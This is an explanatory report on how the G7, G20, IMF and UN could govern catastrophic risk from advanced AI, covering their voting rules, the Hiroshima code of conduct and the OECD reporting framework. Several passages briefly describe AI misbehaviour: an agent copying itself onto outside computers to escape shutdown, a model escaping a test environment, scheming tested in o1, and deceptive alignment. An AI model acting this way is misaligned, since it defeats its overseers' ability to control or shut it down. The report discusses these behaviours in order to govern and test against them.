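# The G7, G20, IMF and UN and the governance of risk from advanced AI

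## The four bodies and what each can decide

"Advanced AI" means frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models at a given time, and the systems that people build on them. Some researchers and officials fear that it could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or lasting social collapse, up to human extinction. Four intergovernmental bodies could help states agree on what to do about that risk: the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies; the Group of Twenty (G20), which adds the large emerging economies; the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and reviews the world's economies; and the United Nations (UN), to which almost every state belongs.

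Governments founded all four bodies for purposes other than governing AI. The UN and the IMF date from the end of the Second World War, the G7 from the economic troubles of the 1970s and the G20 from the financial crises of the late 1990s. None of them can give orders to AI companies. But they differ a great deal in who takes part and how many participants must agree, and those rules determine much of what each could do.

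### Misuse, loss of control and why borders matter

Misuse is deliberate harmful use of AI by people, for example in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. Loss of control, as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it, means that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. In misuse, the AI does what its user wants, as when a terrorist group gets a model's help with a pathogen. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, for example if an AI agent copied itself onto outside computers to escape a shutdown.

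The two dangers also need different remedies. Against misuse, a developer can restrict who gets access, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and guard it against theft. Those measures do little when the danger comes from the system itself. For that, the developer needs tests that reveal how the model behaves when it is free to act, ways to confine it and an off switch that works. The two dangers can also occur together, since a criminal might release an agent and then lose control of it.

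Advanced AI models and the harm they can cause both cross borders easily. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it wherever there are enough computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. Even if it keeps them private, it can sell access to customers all over the world, and the harm may spread beyond the user's own country. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, reports that the release that year of Mythos, an American model, shocked all the G7 leaders because it exposed how vulnerable their cybersecurity systems were, in both government and private industry.

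A government can regulate the use of AI on its own territory and still be exposed to decisions that a company makes under another government's laws. Governments of countries where leading developers are based may each hesitate to slow their own companies while a rival's carry on. This racing problem is discussed later, with the other obstacles.

### Soft law and binding law

Governments can respond to a shared danger with soft law or binding law. Soft law consists of agreed principles, codes and declarations that create expectations but no legal duty, so a state that ignores a declaration suffers embarrassment at most. Binding international law comes mostly from treaties and from decisions that a treaty authorises some body to take. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, and other states may demand that it stop and make amends.

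Treaties are not simply stronger than soft law. Negotiators can finish a declaration in weeks, and states will sign declarations that they would never ratify as treaties. Parliaments sometimes copy soft law into statutes, which makes it binding. Treaties often go unenforced because there is no world police force and the injured states must decide for themselves whether to pursue a violation.

Duties agreed in these bodies usually fall on states. A rule for the companies that train frontier models takes effect only when a government with authority over them writes it into its own law. Much therefore depends on whether the few governments with that authority have agreed to anything.

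### The G7 and the G20

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. It has no charter, no permanent secretariat and no power to make binding decisions. One member holds the presidency for a year, sets the agenda and hosts the meetings. France held it in 2026, with a leaders' summit at Evian in June. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts beforehand. The host pays for the meetings and staffs them with its own civil servants, so a topic can lose the officials responsible for it when the presidency passes to another member.

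Participants decide by consensus, without a vote, so a text passes only if none of them objects. One determined government can therefore remove a sentence or block a whole communiqué. The host can then publish a statement in its own name, which commits no one else.

The G7 has no inspectors and no penalties, so keeping the promises is up to the members, and academics do some of the tracking. Kirton's G7 Research Group, at the University of Toronto, puts members' compliance with their summit commitments on AI and quantum computing at 74 percent, with the United States at 76. For the AI, quantum and digital commitments of the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, Kirton reports an average of 91 percent, and 84 for the United States. The group gives a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure, then converts the average to a percentage. A member that partially complies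 with every commitment therefore scores 50, and 74 percent corresponds to an average of +0.48. These scores are respectable for promises that nobody can enforce, but they also depend on how much the members promised. A government can comply fully with a promise to "explore" or "promote" something without changing what any developer does.

Like the G7, the G20 has a yearly presidency and no charter, secretariat or power to bind its members. Those members are the European Union, the African Union and nineteen countries: the seven of the G7 plus Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. Because China, Russia and the United States all belong, consensus matters more in the G20 than in the G7 but is much harder to reach.

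The American G20 presidency of 2026 shows how much the chair can decide. In October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out its priorities. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), a news report on the statement, lists them as productivity, global imbalances, private sector engagement, financial literacy, sovereign debt and financial sector innovation, but not AI risk. Other members cannot add a subject to the agenda against the chair's wishes, though they can withhold consent from the chair's proposals. Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*, published in November, counted objections from China and a disagreement with South Africa among the barriers to results after almost a year of American leadership.

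### The International Monetary Fund

The IMF rests on a treaty, the Articles of Agreement, and has 191 member countries, a staff of about 3,000 and its own money. It is a specialised agency of the UN, but the UN General Assembly cannot tell it what to do. Specialised agencies are legally independent, with their own rules, membership and finances, as the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) explains.

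The IMF's income comes largely from its lending. Reuters (2026) reported in May that the Fund expected net income of about 2.5 billion dollars for the financial year just ended, and that its board had approved a net administrative budget of 1.6 billion for the next. Because the Fund covers its own costs, it can take up a new line of research without asking for contributions.

The Fund has two main ways of influencing governments. One is surveillance, its regular review of members' economies and the world economy. Members must submit to the review but are free to ignore the advice that follows. The other is lending, which gives the Fund leverage because it pays in instalments and can stop. In a typical case, Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, describes a 48-month loan to Ethiopia of roughly 3.4 billion dollars, of which the Fund released another 464 million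 in July 2026 after its board completed the fifth review. But this leverage works only on countries that need the money, and the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are, do not borrow from the IMF.

The IMF's Board of Governors, whose members are usually finance ministers or central bank heads, holds the highest authority and delegates most of it to an Executive Board of 25 directors. The directors normally decide by consensus and only sometimes vote formally, according to the IMF (2024). They reach consensus knowing how a vote would come out, and countries' shares of the votes are very unequal. *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020), by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the two institutions, listed eight countries that each had their own director, including the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom. Ethiopia shares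 a director with 16 other African countries, and together the 17 hold 1.40 percent of the votes.

A member's votes depend on its quota, the financial share that it subscribes, which broadly follows the size of its economy. Every member gets the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the Fund's unit of account) of quota:

votes of a member = basic votes + (quota in SDRs ÷ 100,000)

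Ethiopia's quota of 300.7 million SDRs yields 3,007 votes. It has 4,459 in all, so the basic votes come to 1,452. The United States holds 17.42 percent of total quotas of about 476.4 billion SDRs, or some 83 billion, which yields roughly 830,000 votes; the same 1,452 on top hardly matter. All 191 members together have about 5.04 million. The American share is therefore 16.49 percent, the figure that Yaregal takes from the Fund's records of August 2026. (Figures of 17.4 percent for American "voting power", which turn up even in official briefings, are really the quota share.)

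Most IMF decisions, including those on loans, need only a simple majority of the votes cast. The Articles require 85 percent of the total voting power for certain important decisions. The United States holds 16.49 percent, so if every other member votes in favour, the total is 83.51 percent. That is 1.49 points short, or about 75,000 votes, so the decision fails.

Any member with more than 15 percent could do the same, but no other member comes close. Japan has 6.47 percent of quotas and China 6.40, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). Other members can block a decision only by combining their votes. Japan, China and Germany together have enough. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa fall just short, with 14.82 percent of quotas and a slightly lower share of votes.

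The IMF (2016) lists the decisions that need 85 percent of the votes, including changes in quotas, sales of gold, new allocations of SDRs, the expulsion of a member and amendments to the Articles. The Bretton Woods Project describes the rule more broadly, as applying to "substantive issues" in general, but some important decisions fall outside it. Suspending a member's voting rights, for example, takes 70 percent, which the United States cannot block by itself. The rule on amendments is the one that matters for AI, because governments would probably have to amend the Articles to give the Fund a formal duty to police the risks of frontier models. An amendment needs three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the votes, so the United States could block it alone.

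The United States can block a decision without choosing to, because the rule counts total voting power and abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting against. For example, a quota increase that the governors agreed in December 2023 takes effect only when members with 85 percent of total *quotas* have consented in writing, a slightly different test with the same consequence. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had done so. The United States had not, and without it the total would have reached only about 82.6 percent even if every other member had consented. The American government was not opposed. The reporter David Lawder wrote that Bessent had committed himself to winning the approval of Congress, but that a spending bill passed in early March had left the increase out. In May 2026 the Fund's board postponed the deadline again, to 15 November, according to the IMF's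 *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

Blocking is a limited kind of power, however. Political scientists often measure a member's voting power with the Banzhaf index, which is the share of all possible coalitions of the other members that would fail without that member and pass with it. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites work by Leech from 2002, who found that American power in the Fund is much greater than the country's nominal vote share but declines steeply as the required majority rises. At 85 percent, every winning coalition must include the United States, but very few coalitions win, so other members also gain chances to obstruct. At 100 percent, Ethiopia would have exactly as much power as the United States. Leech also concluded that the 85 percent rule severely limits the Fund's ability to make decisions, which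 would be a serious fault in a body that had to keep up with a fast-moving technology.

The United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, wants the Fund to focus on its core work. In his October 2026 statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent praised the Fund for "getting back to basics", urged it to go further, and argued that new priorities should mean cutting lower-value work. Staff can study AI where it affects growth, jobs or financial stability, because the existing mandate covers those. A role in catastrophic risk as such would need American support, and this policy gives little reason to expect it.

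### The United Nations

"The UN" can mean several bodies with very different powers. The General Assembly has all 193 member states, with one vote each. Most resolutions need a simple majority of those voting, important questions need two-thirds, and no state has a veto. The Assembly can only make recommendations to governments, so its resolutions on AI are soft law however large the majority. It controls the UN's budget (roughly 3.5 billion dollars a year, excluding peacekeeping), and it can create new bodies and assign them work. It created the Scientific Panel, whose 40 experts assess evidence but do not prescribe policy.

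The Security Council is much smaller, with fifteen seats, and can impose legal duties on every UN member. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. In 2026 these are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Where the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force. It has extended that power beyond particular wars to general dangers. In 2004, for example, it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Nothing in the Charter would prevent it from treating an AI system beyond human control in the same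 way.

The obstacle is the vote. Article 27 requires nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which in practice means that none of the five votes against. Suppose the Council has before it a draft that would oblige every state to make AI developers report serious incidents of loss of control:

- Fourteen members vote for it and China votes against. The draft fails. It would fail equally if the one opponent were the United States, France, Russia or the United Kingdom.
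- Nine vote for it and six abstain, four of the permanent members among them. The draft passes and binds all 193 states, including those that abstained.
- Eight vote for it, seven abstain and nobody votes against. The draft fails for want of a ninth vote.

The second case is rare, but *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, from The Procedure of the UN Security Council, records that resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. So a permanent member that dislikes a measure on AI, but does not want to be seen blocking it, can abstain and let it pass. At the IMF, a US abstention can block a measure.

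The last case gives the elected members some weight too, since any seven of the ten can stop a draft by withholding their votes.

A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but Article 27 contains no such duty for decisions on sanctions and force. A permanent member could therefore veto binding measures that followed an accident at one of its own laboratories. Procedural decisions need nine votes and cannot be vetoed, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains. Putting an item on the agenda counts as procedural, so no permanent member can prevent the Council from debating AI on its own.

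Since 2022, the General Assembly has been able to meet and examine each veto cast by a permanent member of the Security Council, according to Global Issues' *Journey of a Security Council resolution* (2024). The Assembly can make that member explain its veto in public, but it cannot overturn the result.

The UN's specialised agencies include the IMF, the International Telecommunication Union, which works on technical standards, and UNESCO, which covers education, science and culture. Each has its own members, staff and budget, and only the powers its founding treaty gives it. None of those treaties allows an agency to inspect or license frontier models. States would have to negotiate a new treaty to create an agency with such powers, and states that did not join would have no obligations to it. The Security Council could set up a more modest body as a subsidiary organ under Article 29 of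 the UN Charter, provided that no permanent member objected.

### Where the states with leading AI developers sit

Companies in the United States and China make nearly all the most capable AI models. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Mistral AI, a smaller developer, is in Paris.

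The United States, the United Kingdom and France belong to all four bodies and hold permanent seats on the Security Council. China also has a permanent seat and belongs to the G20 and the IMF, but not to the G7. Its absence makes agreement in the G7 easier to reach but less useful. The G7's members are allies with similar legal systems, and according to Kirton, their leaders all want to prevent China from winning the AI race, which is a poor basis for inviting China to accept common limits. China also has the strongest grievance of any IMF member. It ranks third there by votes, behind Japan, yet its economy made up 17.7 percent of world output in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, nearly three times its share of quotas.

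The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto a binding Security Council decision and withhold consensus in the G20. Only the United States can block the IMF's most important decisions by itself.

| Body | Members | Legal basis | How a decision passes | Staff and money | Means of making members comply | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 countries, with the EU taking part | None; custom | Consensus | The presidency's own officials and budget | Peer pressure, outside scorekeeping | US in, China out |
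| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None; custom | Consensus | The presidency's own officials and budget | Peer pressure | Both in |
| IMF | 191 countries | Treaty (Articles of Agreement) | Usually consensus; otherwise weighted votes, with 70% or 85% for listed decisions | About 3,000 staff; net budget of $1.6 billion | Loan conditions for borrowers, advice for the rest; suspension or expulsion for breach of the Articles | Both in; US (16.49% of votes) can block 85% decisions alone |
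| UN General Assembly | 193 countries | Treaty (UN Charter) | One vote each; simple or two-thirds majority | UN Secretariat; regular budget of roughly $3.5 billion | Recommendations and publicity | Both in; no veto |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries, 5 of them permanent | Treaty (UN Charter) | Nine votes and no veto; nine votes alone on procedure | UN Secretariat | Binding decisions, sanctions, force | Both permanent, each with a veto |
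| Other UN specialised agencies | Varies | A separate treaty for each | Varies | Their own | Whatever each treaty provides | Varies |

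## 2018 to 2025: the G7 moves from principles to reports by AI companies

### Early principles, 2018 to 2020

At their June 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, G7 leaders endorsed a common vision for AI made up of twelve commitments. Most of these concerned investment, skills, privacy, women's participation and the use of AI by small firms. The commitment most closely related to danger was a promise to improve digital security. The text did not mention weapons made with AI's help or systems that people might be unable to stop.

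The following May, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies that studies economic policy and sets standards, adopted its non-binding AI Principles. Five call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights, is transparent, is robust and safe, and has someone accountable for it. Another five recommend policies, such as funding research and preparing workers. The G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's a month later. Under the 2019 text, AI systems should pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. That wording is broad enough to cover both a faulty robot lawnmower and a pathogen designed with a chatbot. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

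Canada and France had meanwhile been promoting a standing forum of experts. It opened in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with fourteen countries and the European Union as founders. The United States had feared that the forum would lead to regulation and joined late. The expert groups worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and innovation, but none was devoted to catastrophic risk. This is understandable, since the best language models of 2020 could write a passable page but could not carry out a long task by themselves. The Partnership merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. According to the OECD, the Partnership's current tasks include getting more organisations to report under the scheme that grew out of the Hiroshima Process.

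### The Hiroshima Process and its code of conduct

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By May 2023, when Japan hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima, millions of people were using generative AI (models that produce text, images or code), and several prominent researchers were publicly warning about its more capable successors. The leaders responded by starting the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, attributes the decision to the rapid spread of generative models.

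On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct, both for organisations that develop advanced AI, and promised to review them as the technology changed. By 1 December, when the digital ministers endorsed a complete package, they had extended the principles to those who deploy and use AI and added a twelfth on responsible use. *The Gender Code* (2025) lists the package's four parts as an analysis of risks and opportunities, guiding principles for everyone in the AI industry, the code for developers, and joint projects. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the package a promising signal of international alignment.

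The principles and the code overlap almost entirely, since each of the code's eleven actions takes one principle and fills in the detail. Under the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers should:

1. find, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life;
2. watch for weaknesses and misuse after release;
3. report publicly on what each system can and cannot do;
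4. share information and report incidents;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. secure their systems, including the model weights;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content;
8. give priority to safety research;
9. apply AI to problems such as climate change and disease;
10. support international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code's first action covers dangerous capabilities. Developers should consider how a model could "lower barriers to entry" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and how useful it could be for cyberattacks. They should also consider the risk of models "making copies of themselves" or training other models, which is the closest the code comes to addressing loss of control, though it does not use that term. Another item concerns chain reactions that "could affect up to an entire city",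 which is an oddly low upper limit for a list that also includes nuclear weapons.

The same action covers testing, which should take place in secure environments and "at several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle in particular before deployment". Developers should use both their own testers and independent outsiders. The G7 did not set a standard that systems must pass, so a company that finds a dangerous capability must decide for itself whether the remaining risk is reasonable. One general sentence rules out systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the G7 did not assign anyone to decide which systems those are.

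Under the code, developers should "work towards" responsible reporting of incidents. The information they should share includes "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" and attempts to get round safeguards. The code does not define an incident, set a deadline or name an office to receive reports. Developers should inform public authorities "as appropriate". A company whose model escaped from a test environment could therefore tell a few competitors, say nothing publicly and still reasonably argue that it had followed the code.

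These gaps were partly deliberate. The G7 described the code as interim guidance while governments developed more lasting rules, and left each government free to implement it in its own way. The EU was then completing a binding AI Act and the United States was relying on voluntary promises from companies, so a stricter text would have been hard to agree by consensus. The G7 also committed to proposing ways to monitor whether developers followed the code.

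### How the reporting framework works

Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024. Ministers meeting in Trento on 15 March committed to monitoring, and the G7's digital working group then asked the OECD to find a suitable mechanism, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer. The G7 agreed on the questions and basic rules at the end of the year, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025.

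The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections: risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency about systems, governance and incidents, labelling of AI content, safety research, and wider human interests. Most questions allowed free-text answers of any length. An organisation could answer for the whole company or for particular models.

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership or another place that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. This excludes companies based in China. The first organisations to report included a preparatory school in South Korea.

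The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. The OECD then publishes the answers in full. Its staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, that no question is blank and that the links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. On its page of submitted reports, the OECD says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

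The OECD can remove an organisation from the list if its answers turn out to be untrue or if it has acted inconsistently with them. This is the framework's only sanction, and it depends on somebody outside the organisation finding the discrepancy. Outsiders cannot check much of what a company writes about its internal tests.

### OpenAI's answer on severe risks

The opening question is how the organisation defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers with the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy for the most serious dangers. Staff test each model's capabilities in several areas and record the results on a scorecard. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys a model that reaches the level "High", or further develops one that reaches "Critical".

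For example, if testers found that a model gave real help with biological weapons and scored it "High", OpenAI could keep training it and using it internally but could not release it until safeguards were in place. If they scored it "Critical", OpenAI would also have to stop training it. This distinction matters for loss of control, because a system that is dangerous in itself may do harm before it is released.

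In later answers, OpenAI describes how it finds out which level a model has reached. It tests for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities and for autonomy, meaning the ability to act without human help. It also pays outsiders to attack the model. More than 100 of them, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before its launch. The American and British AI safety institutes have worked with the company on testing, as have two independent groups, METR and Apollo. METR tested a later model, o1, for autonomy, and Apollo tested o1 for scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of its own aims.

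This is useful, and more specific than anything in the code. But the answer does not define "High" or "Critical" for any kind of danger, explain when safeguards are sufficient, or give any test results. Readers have to look for those in OpenAI's other publications. The form allowed only a yes or no answer on whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks, and OpenAI answered "yes".

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers loss of control more directly. The company sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. It also runs "early warning" evaluations with an alert threshold, meant to show when a model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests. So at least two leading developers were reporting on dangers that the governments'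 text barely addressed.

### Who has reported

Nineteen organisations had reported by the end of April 2025, and 25 by the end of that year. In May 2026 the OECD introduced version 2.0 of the form, and on 2 October it published 31 reports that used it. Four more followed in November.

Most of the increase came from French organisations. None of the 25 organisations in the first round was French, but nine of the 31 are, including a Paris transport operator and a marketplace for freelancers. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. Sixteen of the original 25 returned, assuming the one unnamed American entry on the list is Google. It very probably is, since Google's 2025 entry also lacks a name. Amazon is the most important of the nine that did not return.

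The table combines the OECD's list as of 30 November 2026 with Bogen and colleagues' page counts for the first round.

| Developer | First round, 2025 | Version 2.0, by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, 30 pages | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, 10 pages | Yes |
| Google | Yes, 28 pages | Very probably |
| Microsoft | Yes, 60 pages | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, 23 pages | No, though it had pledged to |
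| Cohere (Canada) | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI (France) | No | No, though it had pledged to |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba (China) | No | No |

More than 50 organisations pledged to report when version 2.0 was launched, according to the OECD (2026). By the end of November about twenty had done so. Most of the rest are small French firms, whose absence does little harm to knowledge about catastrophic risk. The absence of Meta and xAI, which both train very large models, matters far more, as does the absence of every Chinese developer.

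### The quality of the reports

The OECD published its own, largely positive analysis of the first 20 reports in September 2025. Leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, the OECD (2025) said, and many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, discussed the same analysis but emphasised how widely the reports varied, partly because the form was loosely structured.

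Bogen and colleagues conducted the most thorough independent study. They read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped to design or use the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote as developers, six as deployers, and the rest as some combination. A telecoms company's account of its ethics committee is hard to compare with an AI laboratory's account of its tests for bioweapons, even when both answer the same question.

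Most answers were also too general for anyone to verify. Companies seldom distinguished between what they already did and what they planned to do. They described attack exercises and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. This was partly because many questions on the form were variants of "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer honestly without explaining how.

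Bogen and colleagues also found that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail and pointed to their own publications instead, even though they could have given the most. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is an extreme case. Asked how it classifies risks, the company replied with one sentence directing the reader to a section of its website, and it answered most other questions the same way.

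The objection is that web pages change, not that Anthropic was hiding something, since it publishes a great deal about safety. The report refers readers to the risk section of Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, which now mentions SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, five months after the report. Anyone who follows the reference today finds revised text, and cannot tell from the report what Anthropic was disclosing in April 2025. This defeats much of the purpose of a yearly report, which is to let outsiders see what has changed.

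Version 2.0 is meant to fix some of these problems. Model developers, application developers and deployers now get questions suited to their role, some questions are multiple-choice, and the form covers AI agents. These changes should make reports easier to compare, but a multiple-choice answer is no easier to verify than a written one and may contain less information. The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026.

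### The case against the framework and the reply

The main criticism of the framework is that companies choose whether to report, write the reports themselves and face no audit. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls it "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". The researchers also searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies. Misalignment is one of the main routes to loss of control, and these findings suggest that companies are likely to report little about it when they are free to choose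 what they disclose.

Supporters answer that some common disclosure is better than none and that companies would not have joined anything stricter. Business at OECD, which represents employers and industry, calls the framework a promising potential tool for "coherent global AI governance". Bogen and colleagues, despite their criticisms, found that filling in the form helped organisations clarify who was responsible for what and notice gaps in their policies. Customers can use the reports to question a supplier, and journalists, courts and former employees can test the specific claims that companies publish.

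The claim that the reports are comparable is the weakest part of this defence. The OECD itself published an article acknowledging that comparability was "sometimes limited" in the first round. Companies' motives are mixed here too, because only firms with strong practices gain from being compared with their rivals. Bogen and colleagues report that participants objected when University of Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

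Saeri and colleagues make a better argument, based on climate policy. Companies first reported their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, then a common format emerged, and finally governments made reporting compulsory. When the United Kingdom did this, the listed companies affected cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to their European peers. On this view, the Hiroshima framework is an early stage of something more useful. But the UK cuts followed a legal requirement, and auditors can check emissions because they are measured in tonnes. There is still no agreed unit for the danger of a frontier model. The analogy therefore supports the framework only if governments eventually make reporting compulsory. California has done a version of this with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state.

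The other defence of the Hiroshima AI Process is its reach. In May 2024 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, open to countries outside the G7 that support the process. According to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, the group had 69 countries and the EU by August 2026, and a parallel community of companies and international organisations had 52 partners by October. The group has about ten times as many members as the G7, including governments that would have had no part in writing a G7 text. The G7's digital ministers also treated the process as a foundation when they discussed frontier models in October 2026.

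However, joining the Friends Group commits a country to very little. *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, outlines the group's plan for 2026, which consists of voluntary activities such as seminars, workshops on the reporting framework and a study of how the framework fits with national rules. No member has to make its companies report. All 35 reports under version 2.0 came from nine countries, five of them in the G7. The group has spread the G7's vocabulary much further than its reporting, and it has not brought in China's developers, whose practices outsiders would most like to know more about.

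### Kananaskis and the turn to adoption

While the OECD was collecting the first reports, the leaders' interest was shifting. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, they issued a statement entitled "AI for Prosperity", in which they promised to speed up the use of AI in government, help small and medium-sized businesses adopt it, deal with its energy demand and work with developing countries. They still wanted AI to be secure and trustworthy, but made no commitment on dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

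Technology remained high on the agenda. According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), digital matters made up 47 percent of all commitments in the leaders' declarations at Kananaskis, the peak of a rise that began after 2009. But the purpose had changed. The American administration that took office in January 2025 had immediately revoked its predecessor's main order on AI safety and regarded regulation as a threat to American leadership. Because the G7 decides by consensus, this position was probably enough to keep stronger language out. Canada, the host, did little to push for such language, since its new government had just appointed a minister for AI whose priority was adoption.

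The G7 Research Group's published compliance scores are averages, so they can hide a refusal by the government that matters most. Each of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU) gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for non-compliance, and the average is converted to a percentage. If six members comply fully and two comply partially, the average is +0.75, or 87.5 percent. The result is the same if seven comply fully and one does not comply. For frontier AI, the government that matters most is usually the United States, so its separate score for Kananaskis, seven points below the average, is useful.

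The high average for Kananaskis is also less impressive than it looks, because most of its promises on AI were to promote a technology that every member already wanted to promote. The G7 Research Group scores only governments, and neither its percentages nor the OECD's list of reports measures how far OpenAI, Google or any other developer has followed the code of conduct.

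## 2021 to early 2026: the UN sets up a scientific panel and a global dialogue

### From ethics to the Security Council

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021, before the UN's members discussed AI's gravest dangers. Like the G7's code of conduct, the Recommendation is not legally binding, but it covers far more countries. Under it, governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should have the final say over life-and-death decisions. The United States had no vote on the text because it was outside UNESCO from the end of 2018 until 2023.

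UNESCO followed this up with two tools. A government can use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to find gaps in its own laws and institutions, and the Ethical Impact Assessment to examine a particular system, such as one a ministry plans to buy. The UN General Assembly took note of both in *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Neither tool tests a model for dangerous capabilities. UNESCO finished its recommendation a year before ChatGPT came out, when governments worried mainly about discrimination, privacy and surveillance.

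The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, chaired by the United Kingdom. Secretary-General António Guterres warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to kill on a large scale, and that malfunctioning systems were also a danger. He welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body and suggested several models for it, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review published research. A month earlier he had told reporters that he would favour an AI agency similar to the IAEA, but that only member states could create it. By early 2026 the UN had set up a scientific panel similar to the IPCC, but no agency like the IAEA.

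### The Advisory Body decides against an agency

In October 2023 Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations. The members, who served in a personal capacity, included James Manyika of Google, one of the two chairs; Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on extinction risk. Their terms of reference invited them to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency.

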